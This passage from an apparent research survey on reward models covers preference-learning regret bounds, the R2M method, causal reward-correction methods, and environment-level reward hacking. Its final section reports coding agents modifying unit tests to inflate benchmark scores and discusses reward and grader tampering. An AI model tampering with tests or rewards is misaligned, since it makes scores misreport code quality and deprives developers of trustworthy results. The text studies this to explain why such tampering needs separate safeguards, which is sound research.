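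A variant of the method has cumulative regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret per round tends to zero. The proof requires a small, discrete environment and a true reward that is linear in known features. In simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer preferences. The preferences came from a simulated Bradley–Terry model, and none of the tasks involved text.

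Updating the reward model without new judgements is less promising. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, which adjusts the reward model during reinforcement learning by giving it the policy's internal states. R2M raised win rates on AlpacaEval by 5.2 to 8.0 points and length-controlled win rates by 2.9 to 6.1. But its training pairs are the answers that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest. If the highest-scoring answer contained the odd phrase, R2M would train the reward model to prefer that phrase even more strongly.

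### Failures outside the text

Crome, InfoRM, DIR, CausalRM and related methods correct the scores that learned reward models give to text, and have mostly been tested with models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) places the biases these methods target, such as verbosity and sycophancy, at the feature level. At the environment level, a policy rewrites tests, tampers with the reward or exploits logs and other tools.

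This already happens with coding agents. According to Marklund and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Zhong and colleagues reports that agents modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results. Once an agent does this, its score no longer depends on code quality as the developer intended, however well the original tests measured it.

The causal graphs behind Crome and CausalRM contain a prompt, an answer's attributes and a reward. They don't include a test file or a grader's code, so even a perfect separation of causal from spurious attributes would not address tampering. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward could in principle prohibit tampering if it took the state of the whole system into account. A reward model that takes only the prompt and the answer as input can't do that, so preventing tampering requires other measures, such as denying the agent write access to its tests.
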